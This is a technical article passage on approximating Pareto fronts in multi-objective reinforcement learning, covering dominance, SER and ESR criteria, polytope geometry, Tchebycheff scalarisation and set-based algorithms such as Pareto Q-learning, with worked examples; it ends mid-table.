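# Pareto-front approximation in multi-objective reinforcement learning, and why the front is hard for stakeholders to interpret

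## Background: policies, value vectors and the Pareto front

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The rule the agent learns is its policy, which gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

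In multi-objective reinforcement learning, an agent receives several rewards instead of one, each for a different objective. Objectives often conflict. For example, a public transport system that shortens journeys may pollute more. Usually no policy is best on every objective, so many algorithms return a set of policies, each with a different compromise. They most often aim for the Pareto front, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which is the set of policies that no other available policy beats. One policy beats another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one.

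### The model

The standard formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, which Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) write as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$ in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. In one of their examples, a dam regulates a reservoir. $S$ is the set of states (how much water the reservoir holds) and $A$ is the set of actions (how much water to release). The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state after an action, since rain is uncertain, and $\mu$ gives the probabilities of the starting states. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. These five elements are the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but $\mathbf{R}$ returns a vector of $d \geq 2$ rewards at each step instead of a single number. For the dam, one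 reward is for avoiding floods and the other is for meeting the demand for water.

Over one run of a policy $\pi$, the discounted reward vectors add up to a total, the return:

$$\mathbf{G} = \mathbf{r}_0 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \cdots$$

Averaging the return over chance gives the value vector of the policy, $\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{G}]$.

With one objective, $V^{\pi}$ is a single number, so all policies can be ranked from worst to best, with ties where the values are equal. With several objectives, $V^{\pi}$ is a vector, and one policy may have a higher value on one objective but a lower value on another. Neither policy is then better than the other, and they are not equal either, so value vectors are only partially ordered. "The optimal policy" is therefore undefined until someone specifies how the objectives trade off.

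### Dominance and the front

Some comparisons need no such statement. One value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high in every objective and higher in at least one:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \succ_P \mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \iff (\forall i: V^{\pi}_i \geq V^{\pi'}_i) \wedge (\exists i: V^{\pi}_i > V^{\pi'}_i)$$

The Pareto front is the set of policies that no available policy dominates. People also use the name for the value vectors of those policies.

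A hypothetical programme serves two groups of people and can follow one of four policies. Each policy is deterministic, meaning that it always prescribes the same action in the same situation, and its outcomes are certain.

| Policy | Total reward of group 1 | Total reward of group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 6 |

Going from A to D, each step makes group 1 worse off and group 2 better off, so no policy dominates another and all four are on the front. A fifth policy worth (6, 3) would not be on the front, because B gives group 1 more and group 2 the same amount. Dominance rules out such policies, but it doesn't help choose between A and D, even though A leaves group 2 with almost nothing and D does the same to group 1.

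The objectives in this example are groups, whereas in the reservoir example they are goals. Both uses are common. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) give each stakeholder a separate reward function, and the stakeholders may be demographic groups, parties with an interest in a company or different values. Hayes and colleagues, in their practical guide, are more cautious about treating the two uses alike. They point out that a person normally cares about several objectives at once, so there is no particular reason to expect a method designed to reconcile people, such as voting, to find the right balance between one person's goals.

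### Utility functions and coverage sets

A utility function $u$ turns a value vector into one number and so ranks all policies. Usually nobody knows its exact shape in advance, and researchers assume only that it is increasing, meaning that more of any objective, with no less of the others, never makes the user worse off. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, regard this as a minimal assumption. It has exceptions, however. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents whose utility should fall once they have gathered enough of a resource, so that they leave some for others.

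Under the usual assumption, a dominated policy can never be the only best one, so it is safe to discard dominated policies before anyone knows $u$. Discarding more than that is risky, because each of the four policies on the front is the best choice for some reasonable board. Suppose the programme's board wants as much as possible for group 1, provided that group 2 gets at least some minimum. The board picks A if the minimum is 1, B if it is 3, C if it is 4, and D if it is 6.

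The general notion behind this is the coverage set. For a stated class of utility functions, a coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best one for every function in the class. What it must contain depends on the class:

- If $u$ may be any increasing function of the value vector, the front is a coverage set. Where several policies share a value vector, one of them is enough.
- If $u$ is a weighted sum of the objectives, $u(\mathbf{V}) = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}$, with positive weights that add up to 1, a convex coverage set suffices. It needs a best policy only for each choice of weights, and it can be smaller than the front.

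### Average outcomes and single outcomes

Where chance plays a part, there are two places to apply the utility function. One can average the outcomes first and then score the average. This criterion is called scalarised expected returns (SER). With $\mathbf{G}$ for the return of one run, as before, it is:

$$\mathrm{SER}(\pi) = u\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{G}]\big)$$

Or one can score each outcome and then average the scores, which gives expected scalarised returns (ESR):

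$$\mathrm{ESR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

A daily commute is an example of SER. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, describe a commuter who wants to keep travel costs within a monthly budget and be on time at least 75% of the time. A slow or expensive day does little harm because other days make up for it. If the same commuter must not be late on any day, the criterion becomes ESR. ESR is also the natural choice for a patient facing a single medical treatment, because a good average over many patients does not compensate that patient for a bad outcome.

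The two criteria always agree for weighted sums but can disagree for other utility functions. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of disagreement, a choice between two lotteries. The first returns (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second returns (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. The utility function is $u(\mathbf{x}) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$, which favours extremes.

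| | Average outcome | SER score | ESR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | (3, 3) | 18 | 19 |
| Second option | (1.9, 2.9) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

The first option is better under SER, and the second is narrowly better under ESR. But in the column of averages, (3, 3) dominates (1.9, 2.9), so a front computed from value vectors would discard the second option, which is the one this user should take if the lottery runs only once. The ordinary Pareto front is therefore suited to SER. For ESR, the same paper compares whole distributions of outcomes. It starts from first-order stochastic dominance, which for a single objective means having at least as high a chance of exceeding every possible level. The resulting solution set, called the ESR set, filled a gap that the practical guide had listed as open.

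ESR also makes learning harder because the best action can depend on the rewards already received. Roijers and colleagues consider a user whose utility is the smaller of two reward totals, and an agent that can choose between a reward of (4, 4) and one of (0, 5). If the agent has already collected (3, 3), the first choice brings it to (7, 7) and the second to (3, 8), so the first is better because it gives a utility of 7 rather than 3. If it has collected (5, 0), the totals are (9, 4) and (5, 5), so the second is better, with a utility of 5 rather than 4. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which computes the value of future rewards from the current state alone, so they fail here unless the agent also keeps a record of the rewards it has received.

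Work from 2026 treats ESR and SER less as competing choices. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) combines both in one objective that can score single outcomes and then score the averages of those scores. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) add a third criterion, which applies the utility function to the reward at every step, and argue that real problems may need all three at once. Their example is a company that assigns three workers to three toxic tasks over a 30-day month, where a dose can do harm within a day, over a month or over years. The schedule trained for ESR rotated the workers and kept everyone's monthly dose near the limit, though it sometimes broke the daily one. The schedules trained for SER and for all three criteria together protected the two more skilled workers but not the third. The example shows how a choice that looks technical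 can decide who gets hurt, but the researchers offer it only as a proof of concept, with three training runs per method. Each criterion also had its own learning algorithm, so some of the contrast may come from the algorithms.

The outcomes of the programme's four policies are certain, so each policy has the same score under SER as under ESR.

### Why people compute a front

Finding many policies takes more computation than finding one, and some researchers make a credible case that one is enough. David Silver and three co-authors argued in 2021 that maximising a single reward can account for all of intelligence, and that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that some preferences are not weighted combinations. Someone who puts safety strictly first, and considers cost only to break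 ties, ranks outcomes in a way that no single number can represent. They added that any decision affecting several stakeholders involves several objectives, and that an agent that has only ever received a total reward has no information to guide it when the goals change.

The reservoir shows how the single-reward approach works in practice. Farmers downstream want water stored through winter and spring for the irrigation season, people on the shores want the lake kept low enough not to flood, and the reservoir must also serve hydropower and navigation. An engineer who must produce one reward attaches a large penalty to floods, a bonus to power output and a smaller penalty to unmet demand, then trains the agent and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that the engineer tries only a few settings and so may miss a much better compromise. The numbers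 also give poor control over the outcome, since doubling the reward for power need not double the power produced. Their most serious objection is that the engineer is guessing at the preferences of the people who ought to decide, in this case a government, and they think this responsibility should not be left to engineers when the decision is important.

Their alternative is to show decision makers the outcomes. In a simplified version of the problem with two objectives, flooding and water demand, they trained a learner for 30 rounds and sampled 50 policies in the last one. Eleven of the results were non-dominated, and a council could review eleven pairs of numbers in an afternoon. The psychological reason for working in this order, according to Roijers and colleagues, is that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives.

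The case for computing a Pareto front is strongest when preferences are not settled before training. They may be unknown, as when a transport planner prices pollution using tradable credits, but the price changes daily and the plan takes longer than a day to compute. They may be disputed, as when committee members with different agendas must weigh a faster train line against a beautiful view. They may also change with the government, since military equipment can take more than ten years to build, which is longer than a government lasts. If a set of policies has already been trained, the planner, the committee or the next government can switch policies without retraining.

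It is less clear how far this takes the decision away from engineers, because someone still chooses the objectives, and the front shows only trade-offs between the measured objectives. In an example from the practical guide, a traffic controller treats pollution as a single objective, and only a map of the results reveals that the pollution is concentrated around a school. The remedy is to add an objective and start again, but the people affected can ask for that only if someone shows them the map.

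### Two views of the front

Researchers disagree about whether the Pareto front is the solution to a multi-objective problem or a step towards one. In the axiomatic view, the front is the solution by definition, and algorithms are meant to find it. This view is still common. For example, *PA2D-MORL* (2026) defines dominance, takes the undominated policies as the set to find, and then looks for gaps in its approximation. According to *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization* (2025), a canonical approach in multi-objective optimisation more broadly is to compute the front and then present it to a decision maker, even though it is often too large for anyone to compare all its members.

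The utility-based view, which Roijers and colleagues set out and the practical guide adopts, starts from the fact that only one policy is run in the end. Someone must therefore rank the value vectors, at least implicitly, and the chosen policy should be judged by that ranking. Under this view, one starts with what is known of the user's preferences and the kinds of policy the user will accept (a patient may object to a treatment chosen at random), derives the set of policies to compute, and only then picks an algorithm. Sometimes that set is the Pareto front, in which case computing the front is justified, but often it is smaller. For example, if the programme's board has already agreed that group 2 must get at least 3, nobody needs to compute A.

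The utility-based view seems better for a single user, because it can use knowledge that the axiomatic view ignores. It is less convincing when the objectives represent different people's interests. In its basic form, it assumes one user whose utility function, perhaps hidden, determines the choice of policy. Two groups with a stake in the programme may have different utility functions, and merging them is itself a decision about fairness. Kim, Moondra and colleagues find the front hard to interpret in this setting because it corresponds to no specific notion of welfare.

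## The shape of the front and what weighted sums of rewards can reach

All four of the programme's policies are on the front if the board must pick one and keep to it. If the board may instead toss a fair coin and run B on heads and D on tails, group 1 gets 7 or 1, which averages 4, and group 2 gets 3 or 6, which averages 4.5. The coin toss therefore has the value vector (4, 4.5), which dominates C's (4, 4), so C is on the front only if policies must be deterministic.

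Weighted sums miss C too. If the board puts a weight $w$ on group 1 and $1-w$ on group 2, the policies score as follows:

| Policy | Value vector | Weighted sum | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 1) | $1 + 9w$ | $w$ is above 2/5 |
| B | (7, 3) | $3 + 4w$ | $w$ is between 1/3 and 2/5 |
| C | (4, 4) | $4$ | never |
| D | (1, 6) | $6 - 5w$ | $w$ is below 1/3 |

C always scores 4, whereas the best of the other three always scores at least about 4.33. The coin toss's score is the average of B's and D's, and it beats C for any positive weights, so at least one of B and D must beat C as well. Points of the front that are best for some weighted sum are called supported, and the others, such as C, are called unsupported.

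The result depends on which policies the board mixes. Choosing A with probability one third and D otherwise gives (4, 4.33), which also dominates C but is worse than the coin toss between B and D. If the board may randomise, the programme's front consists of two straight segments, from D to B and from B to A. The board can produce all of the front's infinitely many points by mixing these three policies.

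### Why the achievable values form a polytope

The programme involves a single choice, but the same shape appears in problems with many steps. To see this, describe a policy by how it spends its time. For each state $s$ and action $a$, let $d(s,a)$ be the share of time that the agent spends in $s$ taking $a$, with later steps counting for less, as they do in the return:

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big(p_0(s,a) + \gamma\,p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\big)$$

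Here $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in $s$ and takes $a$ at step $t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. The value vector is then an average of the rewards, weighted by these shares and scaled up:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\mathbf{R}(s,a)$$

where $\mathbf{R}(s,a)$ is the average reward vector for taking $a$ in $s$. Not every list of shares is possible. No share can be negative, and the time spent in a state must equal the time that flows into it, either because runs start there or because earlier actions lead there:

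$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,T(s' \mid s,a)$$

These conditions are linear and there are finitely many of them, so the possible shares form a convex polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces and corners, like a cube. Every point in it corresponds to a policy that, in each state, chooses each action in proportion to that action's share.

The corners correspond to deterministic policies. There is one balance equation per state, and a corner cannot have more positive shares than there are equations. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one positive share, so exactly one action in each state has a positive share. Value vectors depend linearly on the shares, so they also form a polytope, and each of its corners comes from a deterministic policy. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) states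 this result for discounted problems in which every state could be the starting state.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) gives an example small enough to work out by hand, with two states and two actions in each. Whatever the agent does, it has a 50% chance of staying where it is. The discount factor is 0.5. An agent that starts in the first state spends three quarters of its discounted time there and one quarter in the second, so its value vector is 1.5 times the first state's reward plus 0.5 times the second's.

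| Reward chosen in first state | Reward chosen in second state | Value vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) |

These are the four corners of a parallelogram, and the front runs along the two sides that connect the first three. As with C, no deterministic policy in the table dominates the last policy, but a mix of the second and third, worth (10, 4.5), does.

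Lu and colleagues proved that the set of achievable values is convex for stationary policies. These policies use the same action probabilities every time they reach a state, so they cannot pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. For more than a decade, researchers had believed that this set had an irregular shape, and many had blamed weighted sums for the missing parts of their fronts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that convexity also follows from facts about time shares that had been in the literature on constrained decision processes since the 1980s.

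### What weighted sums can reach

Through any point on the front of a convex polytope, you can draw a straight line (or a plane, with three objectives) that leaves the whole polytope on one side. The tilt of the line gives the weights for which that point is best. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states that, if policies may be randomised, the Pareto front consists of exactly the policies that maximise some weighted sum of the rewards with strictly positive weights.

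A weighting that includes a zero can lead a learner to return a dominated policy. In an example from the same paper, two actions both earn 0.8 on the first objective, but one earns 0.2 on the second and the other 0.7. With all the weight on the first objective, the actions tie, and a learner may return the dominated one. That action is only weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does better on every objective at once. A sufficiently small positive weight on the second objective breaks the tie in favor of the better action. Because a polytope has flat faces, every point on its front is best for some weighting without zeros. On a convex set with a curved edge, some points of the front can be best only for a weighting that includes a zero.

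Positive weights turn the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, in which the best policy is best from every state. As Lu and colleagues show for processes that keep returning to every state, a policy on the front for one starting state is therefore on the front for all of them. A policy can be off the front even if no other policy improves on it from all starting states at once. In the two-state example, this is true of an agent that picks each action with probability one half. From the first state it is worth (8.25, 5.25), while another policy is worth (8.25, 6.25).

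An algorithm may not find every point on the front, even though each one maximises some weighted sum. In the two-state example, a weight on the first objective below 1/6 leads to the first corner, a weight between 1/6 and 1/2 to the second, and a higher weight to the third. The points between corners are optimal only when the weight is exactly 1/6 or 1/2, and then all the points on a side tie, so the learner returns an arbitrary one. Lu and colleagues argue that this, together with most algorithms' tendency towards deterministic policies, is why methods based on weighted sums return so few distinct policies.

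To fix this, they add a bonus for randomness to the reward of every objective. The bonus rounds off the flat faces, so that each choice of weights has a single best point and a small change in the weights moves that point only slightly. It also introduces some distortion. On a simulated hopping robot, larger bonuses made learning faster and steadier, but final performance dropped with the largest of the four they tried.

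### When policies must be deterministic

Whether C is worth keeping depends on whether randomising is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues give two cases where it may be unacceptable. A patient may object to a treatment chosen at random, and a dam's policy may have some chance of opening the gates and flooding a town. The medical case is more convincing, because the dam example is only a reason to keep disastrous policies out of the mix, and mixing two safe policies would not create a disastrous one.

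Another reason for caution is that the average (4, 4.5) never occurs. If the programme runs only once, the outcome is (7, 3) or (1, 6). A board that judges each outcome by the worse-off group scores these as 3 and 1, or 2 on average, while C guarantees 4. Under ESR, then, C can be the best choice even though a mix dominates it on averages. If the board cares about averages instead, randomising can help one group without hurting the other. Suppose it wants as much as possible for group 1, with a minimum of 4 for group 2. Among the deterministic policies it must choose C, but running B two times in three and D otherwise gives an average of (5, 4).

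A deterministic policy can sometimes achieve much the same thing by using memory. White showed this in *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). A version of White's example has one state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Among policies that always take the same action, none dominates another. But a policy can also alternate between the first two actions, which is worth

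$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\ \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right)$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, alternating returns about (15.8, 14.2), compared with (10, 10) for always taking the third action. Alternating dominates always taking the third action whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Such a policy is non-stationary because its choice depends on the time step as well as the current state. If the programme ran in rounds and the board could switch between B and D between rounds, alternating would give roughly the average result of the coin toss without randomness, and C would drop off the front again.

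These distinctions determine what an algorithm has to compute. According to the taxonomy of Hayes and colleagues, a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies is enough for weighted sums. It is also enough for any increasing utility function if the user accepts randomising, since the user can mix the corners. A full Pareto set is needed only when the utility function may be non-linear and randomising is ruled out, and it must then include non-stationary policies. Methods for this case are still developing. Existing tabular methods work only for problems that end, according to D'Almeida and Mossé (2026). Their *Design Principles for Tabular Multi-Policy MORL in Infinite Horizons* provides a framework for problems that go on forever, with both stationary and non-stationary policies.

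### Scoring by the worst shortfall

To reach unsupported points without randomising, one needs a different way of turning value vectors into numbers. The best-known option is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best achievable value on each objective and looks only at the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\mathrm{TCH}_{\lambda}(\pi) = \max_i\ \lambda_i\left(V_i^{*} + \iota - V_i^{\pi}\right)$$

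Here $V_i^{*}$ is the highest value that any policy achieves on objective $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the weight of that objective, and $\iota$ is a very small positive number. The policy with the lowest score wins. In the programme, the best achievable values are 10 for group 1 and 6 for group 2. With weight $\lambda$ on group 1 and $1-\lambda$ on group 2, and leaving out $\iota$, every policy wins for some weights:

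| Policy | Shortfall of group 1 | Shortfall of group 2 | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | $\lambda$ is above 5/8 |
| B | 3 | 3 | $\lambda$ is between 1/3 and 5/8 |
| C | 6 | 2 | $\lambda$ is between 2/11 and 1/3 |
| D | 9 | 0 | $\lambda$ is below 2/11 |

The points with equal scores form a right angle instead of a straight line, and the angle's corner can reach into the dent between B and D, where C lies.

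Qiu and colleagues recommend the Tchebycheff form even when randomising is allowed, because it gives control over which point is chosen. Under a weighted sum with $w = 1/3$, B, D and all their mixes tie. Under the Tchebycheff form with $\lambda = 1/4$, the single best choice is a mix of 60% B and 40% D, with value (4.6, 4.2), and nearby weights give nearby mixes.

However, the minimisers can include policies that are only weakly Pareto optimal, unless the minimiser is unique. The maximum also breaks the additivity that the Bellman equation needs. Qiu and colleagues get around this by alternating between updating the policy, updating a set of inner weights, and learning for each objective how well a policy devoted to it could do. They prove that the amount of experience needed grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error in the score. But the algorithms work only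 for randomised policies. They left open the question of an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies, where the Tchebycheff form has its clearest advantage over weighted sums.

### Computing the exact front by walking along its edges

If randomising is allowed and the model is known, the polytope's structure offers a way to compute the front without trying one set of weights after another. Li and colleagues proved that two corners joined by an edge almost always belong to policies that differ in the action they take in just one state. In the two-state example, only the action in the second state changes between (4, 8.5) and (6.5, 8), and only the action in the first state changes between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2).

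The proof uses the fact that every point on an edge is the value of some blend of the policies at its ends. As one policy gradually blends into another, the value vector moves in a straight line if the two differ in one state, but for almost all problems it leaves the line if they differ in more. An edge is straight, so in those problems the policies at its ends must differ in only one state.

The search uses this as follows:

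1. Choose any strictly positive weights and solve the resulting single-reward problem once. This gives a first corner of the front.
2. Evaluate every deterministic policy that differs from the current one in one state's action, and discard the dominated ones.
3. Compute the convex hull of the remaining value vectors and the current one, meaning the smallest convex shape that contains them, and find the faces that meet at the current corner.
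4. Keep the faces that are best for some strictly positive weights. If a face fails this test, check its lower-dimensional parts, down to single edges.
5. Put any new corners in a queue and repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

Step 3 is needed because comparing policies in pairs is not enough. In the two-state example, the policy worth (10, 2.5) passes step 2 even though it lies below the line between two others, which only computing the hull shows. Step 4 matters with three or more objectives. Joining neighbouring corners is enough for two objectives, but with three, a corner may be connected to the rest of the front by a single edge, as in an example from the paper with only four states and three actions.

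The walk can reach any corner of the front from any other. As the weights change gradually from those that favour one corner to those that favour another, the best corner changes only at ties, and edges of the front connect the tied corners.

The search can save a lot of computation, because 8 states and 7 actions give about 5.8 million deterministic policies, but each policy has only 48 neighbours. In tests with 3 rewards, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, the search found every face of the true front. The comparison method builds the hull from all non-dominated deterministic policies, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of actions. These are tiny problems, and the search requires finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and exact knowledge of transitions and rewards. If the model is unknown, errors in evaluating policies could distort the front, and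 Li and colleagues leave that case to future work.

"Almost always" means that the exceptions would have probability zero if the transition probabilities and rewards were drawn at random from a continuous range. But people do not design problems that way. A grid world with deterministic moves and many identical rewards has many exact ties, and could be one of the exceptions.

### Extensions in 2026

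In *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, Luo and Pappas (2026) extend the geometry to problems where each objective is a long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted total. Average cost suits systems that run indefinitely, such as communication networks. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that under every stationary policy the process settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Neighbouring corners of the polytope of time shares again correspond to policies that differ in one state.

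They also give a formula for reaching any point on an edge by randomising in that state alone. Suppose the first policy spends a share $\nu_1$ of its time there and the second a share $\nu_2$. To get a fraction $b$ of the first policy's results and $1-b$ of the second's, the agent should take the first policy's action with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2}$$

If $\nu_1$ is 0.2 and $\nu_2$ is 0.6, an even split requires choosing the first policy's action with probability 1/4, not 1/2, because the agent takes longer to return to the state after that action, so each choice of it counts for longer. If a score depends on average outcomes and rises with every objective, a mix of deterministic policies can maximize it, using no more policies than there are objectives. In one case study, a sensor must decide when to use energy to send its estimate to a receiver. Every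 corner of the front corresponded to a simple threshold rule, which made it possible to compute the exact front without solving any decision problems.

When there is no single best value, *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual Bellman equation with one that applies to a whole set of value functions. The set contains the value functions of all randomised policies that depend only on the current state and the time step, where each value function lists one policy's value vector for every starting state. Adding one more step at the beginning, allowing any choice of action probabilities, gives back exactly the same set. Other sets, including the empty set, also have this property, but the set of policy value functions is the largest.

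The paper also points out that a vector achievable from one state and a vector achievable from another may not be achievable by the same policy. In its example, one action always has cost (1, 0) and the other always has cost (0, 1). Some policy takes only the first action when it starts in one state, and some policy takes only the second when it starts in the other state, but no policy of the kind the paper studies does both, because it would have to remember where it started. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) reports a related problem with White's 1982 equations, some of whose solutions do not come from any policy that depends only on the current state and time. An algorithm that stores a separate front for each state can therefore offer a user combinations of values that no such policy achieves.

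## Algorithms that build the front as a set of policies

Most algorithms that return a set of policies work in one of two ways. Some store a set of value vectors for every state and extend these sets step by step. Others combine the rewards into a single number, train a policy on it, and repeat with different weights or from different starting policies.

### Storing a set of vectors for every state

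White's 1982 equations lead directly to an algorithm, vector value iteration. Ordinary value iteration keeps one number per state, the best total reward the agent can collect in the steps that remain, and works it out for one remaining step, then two, and so on. Vector value iteration keeps a set of value vectors instead. As Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, restate it, the procedure is:

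1. Give every state a set that contains only the zero vector.
2. For one state and one action, list the states that could come next and pick one vector from each of their sets.
3. Discount the picked vectors, add the rewards for the step, and average the results using the transition probabilities. This makes one candidate. Do the same for every other possible pick.
4. Pool the candidates from all actions and discard the dominated ones. What remains is the state's new set.
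5. Repeat from step 2, once for each step of the problem.

Suppose the programme runs for two rounds, the board may choose a different policy in each, and later rewards count in full. After one pass, the set holds the four earlier vectors. The second pass combines each of the four choices with each of these vectors, giving 16 candidates with nine different values. Seven of these values are non-dominated: (20, 2), (17, 4), (14, 6), (11, 7), (8, 9), (5, 10) and (2, 12). Choosing C twice gives (8, 8), which is dominated because choosing B and then D gives (8, 9).

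Randomness increases the number of candidates. Suppose each first-round choice sends the programme at random to one of two districts, each with its own four options. A plan must specify what to do in either district, so each first choice has 4 × 4 = 16 continuations instead of four, and the total rises from 16 candidates to 64. In general, if an action can lead to $k$ states with $n$ vectors each, it produces $n^k$ candidates. Many of them may be non-dominated, so the sets can grow exponentially. Mandow and colleagues knew of no practical application of White's algorithm to general problems.

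After $n$ passes, the sets are exact for policies that run for $n$ steps but only approximate for policies that run forever. One policy can dominate another in the long run without dominating it after any finite number of steps, so the algorithm may never discard the worse one.

### Pareto Q-learning

Vector value iteration requires the transition probabilities and rewards. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) adapted it to an agent that learns by trial and error. They started from Q-learning, which stores one number for each action in each state. After every step, Q-learning moves the number for the action just taken a little towards the reward received plus the best stored value in the next state.

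When an algorithm stores a set of vectors for each state, it's unclear which vector should move towards which vector in the next state's set. Labels for matching pairs soon stop being correct because the sets change during learning. New vectors appear when the agent tries a new action, and old ones drop out when another vector dominates them.

Van Moffaert and Nowé avoid the problem by never storing the sums. For each state $s$ and action $a$, Pareto Q-learning stores the average immediate reward $\bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a)$ and, separately, the set $ND(s,a)$ of non-dominated vectors available from the next state. It adds them only when it needs the result:

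$$Q_{\text{set}}(s,a) = \{\,\bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbf{v} \;:\; \mathbf{v} \in ND(s,a)\,\}$$

The average can then stabilize while the set is still changing. If transitions are random, the agent keeps separate records for each next state it has seen and counts how often each occurs. It combines one vector from each set, weighting them by the observed frequencies, so the number of candidates grows as it does in White's algorithm.

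While learning, the agent also has to choose between actions that each have a set of vectors instead of a single value. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried three rules: pick the action whose set has the largest hypervolume (the volume of objective space it dominates), pick the one with the most non-dominated vectors, or pick at random among actions with at least one such vector. The random rule worked best on average. Under the other two, the agent kept favouring certain actions, so it stopped updating some estimates.

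After learning, a user picks a vector from the starting state's set, and the agent must work out which actions produce it. It has to track how much of the target remains, because non-dominated actions at each step can add up to a dominated total. In the two-round programme, C is a non-dominated choice in both rounds, but choosing it twice gives (8, 8), which is dominated. If the board picks (8, 9), the agent can start with B, which yields (7, 3) and leaves (1, 6) to collect, so the next choice must be D. With a discount factor, the agent also divides the remainder by $\gamma$ before looking for a match. When transitions are random or the estimates are still rough, there may be no exact match, and the agent takes the closest.

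In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, a submarine can head for any of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones are further away, so all ten choices are on the front. Pareto Q-learning with the random rule found all ten. A learner that used ten evenly spaced weights found only the nearest treasure, worth 1 and one step away, and the furthest, worth 124 and 19 steps away. The rest of this front is unsupported, so finer weights would not have helped. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first, because weights steer each run towards one part of the front from the start. Van Moffaert and Nowé argue that Pareto Q-learning converges, but do not prove it. The algorithm handles only problems that end.

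Two later methods changed what the agent learns. *Model-based multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Wiering, Withagen and Drugan, 2014) has the agent estimate the transitions and rewards, then run multi-objective dynamic programming on those estimates, so the method depends on good exploration. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) extends Pareto Q-learning to whole distributions of returns, which matter to users who care about the outcome of a single run.

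### Solving one weighting after another

If weighted sums are good enough, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can find points on the front. The simplest plan is to choose evenly spaced weights and solve one single-reward problem for each. For the programme, with weight $w$ on group 1, five such weights give:

| $w$ | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | D |
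| 0.25 | 3.25 | 4 | 4 | 4.75 | D |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | A |
| 0.75 | 7.75 | 6 | 4 | 2.25 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | A |

Five solves find only D and A, the two policies that treat one group worst. No weights can find C, and the grid has no point between 1/3 and 2/5, the only interval where B is best. A grid in steps of 1/8 would find B in nine solves, but only because it happens to include 3/8. To be certain of hitting an interval this narrow, a grid needs steps smaller than 1/15, which takes 17 solves, and nobody knows in advance how narrow the intervals are.

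Optimistic Linear Support uses the same five solves more effectively. As Shi, Agapitos and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm tests the weights at which known policies tie, called corner weights, starting with those where the estimated improvement is largest. In the programme, it begins with the two extreme weights, which give D and A. Their scores tie at $w = 5/14$. Solving the problem there gives B, which ties with D at 1/3 and with A at 2/5. Solving at these two weights finds nothing better, so the search stops.

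| Solve | $w$ | Best score known before | Best score found | Policy found |
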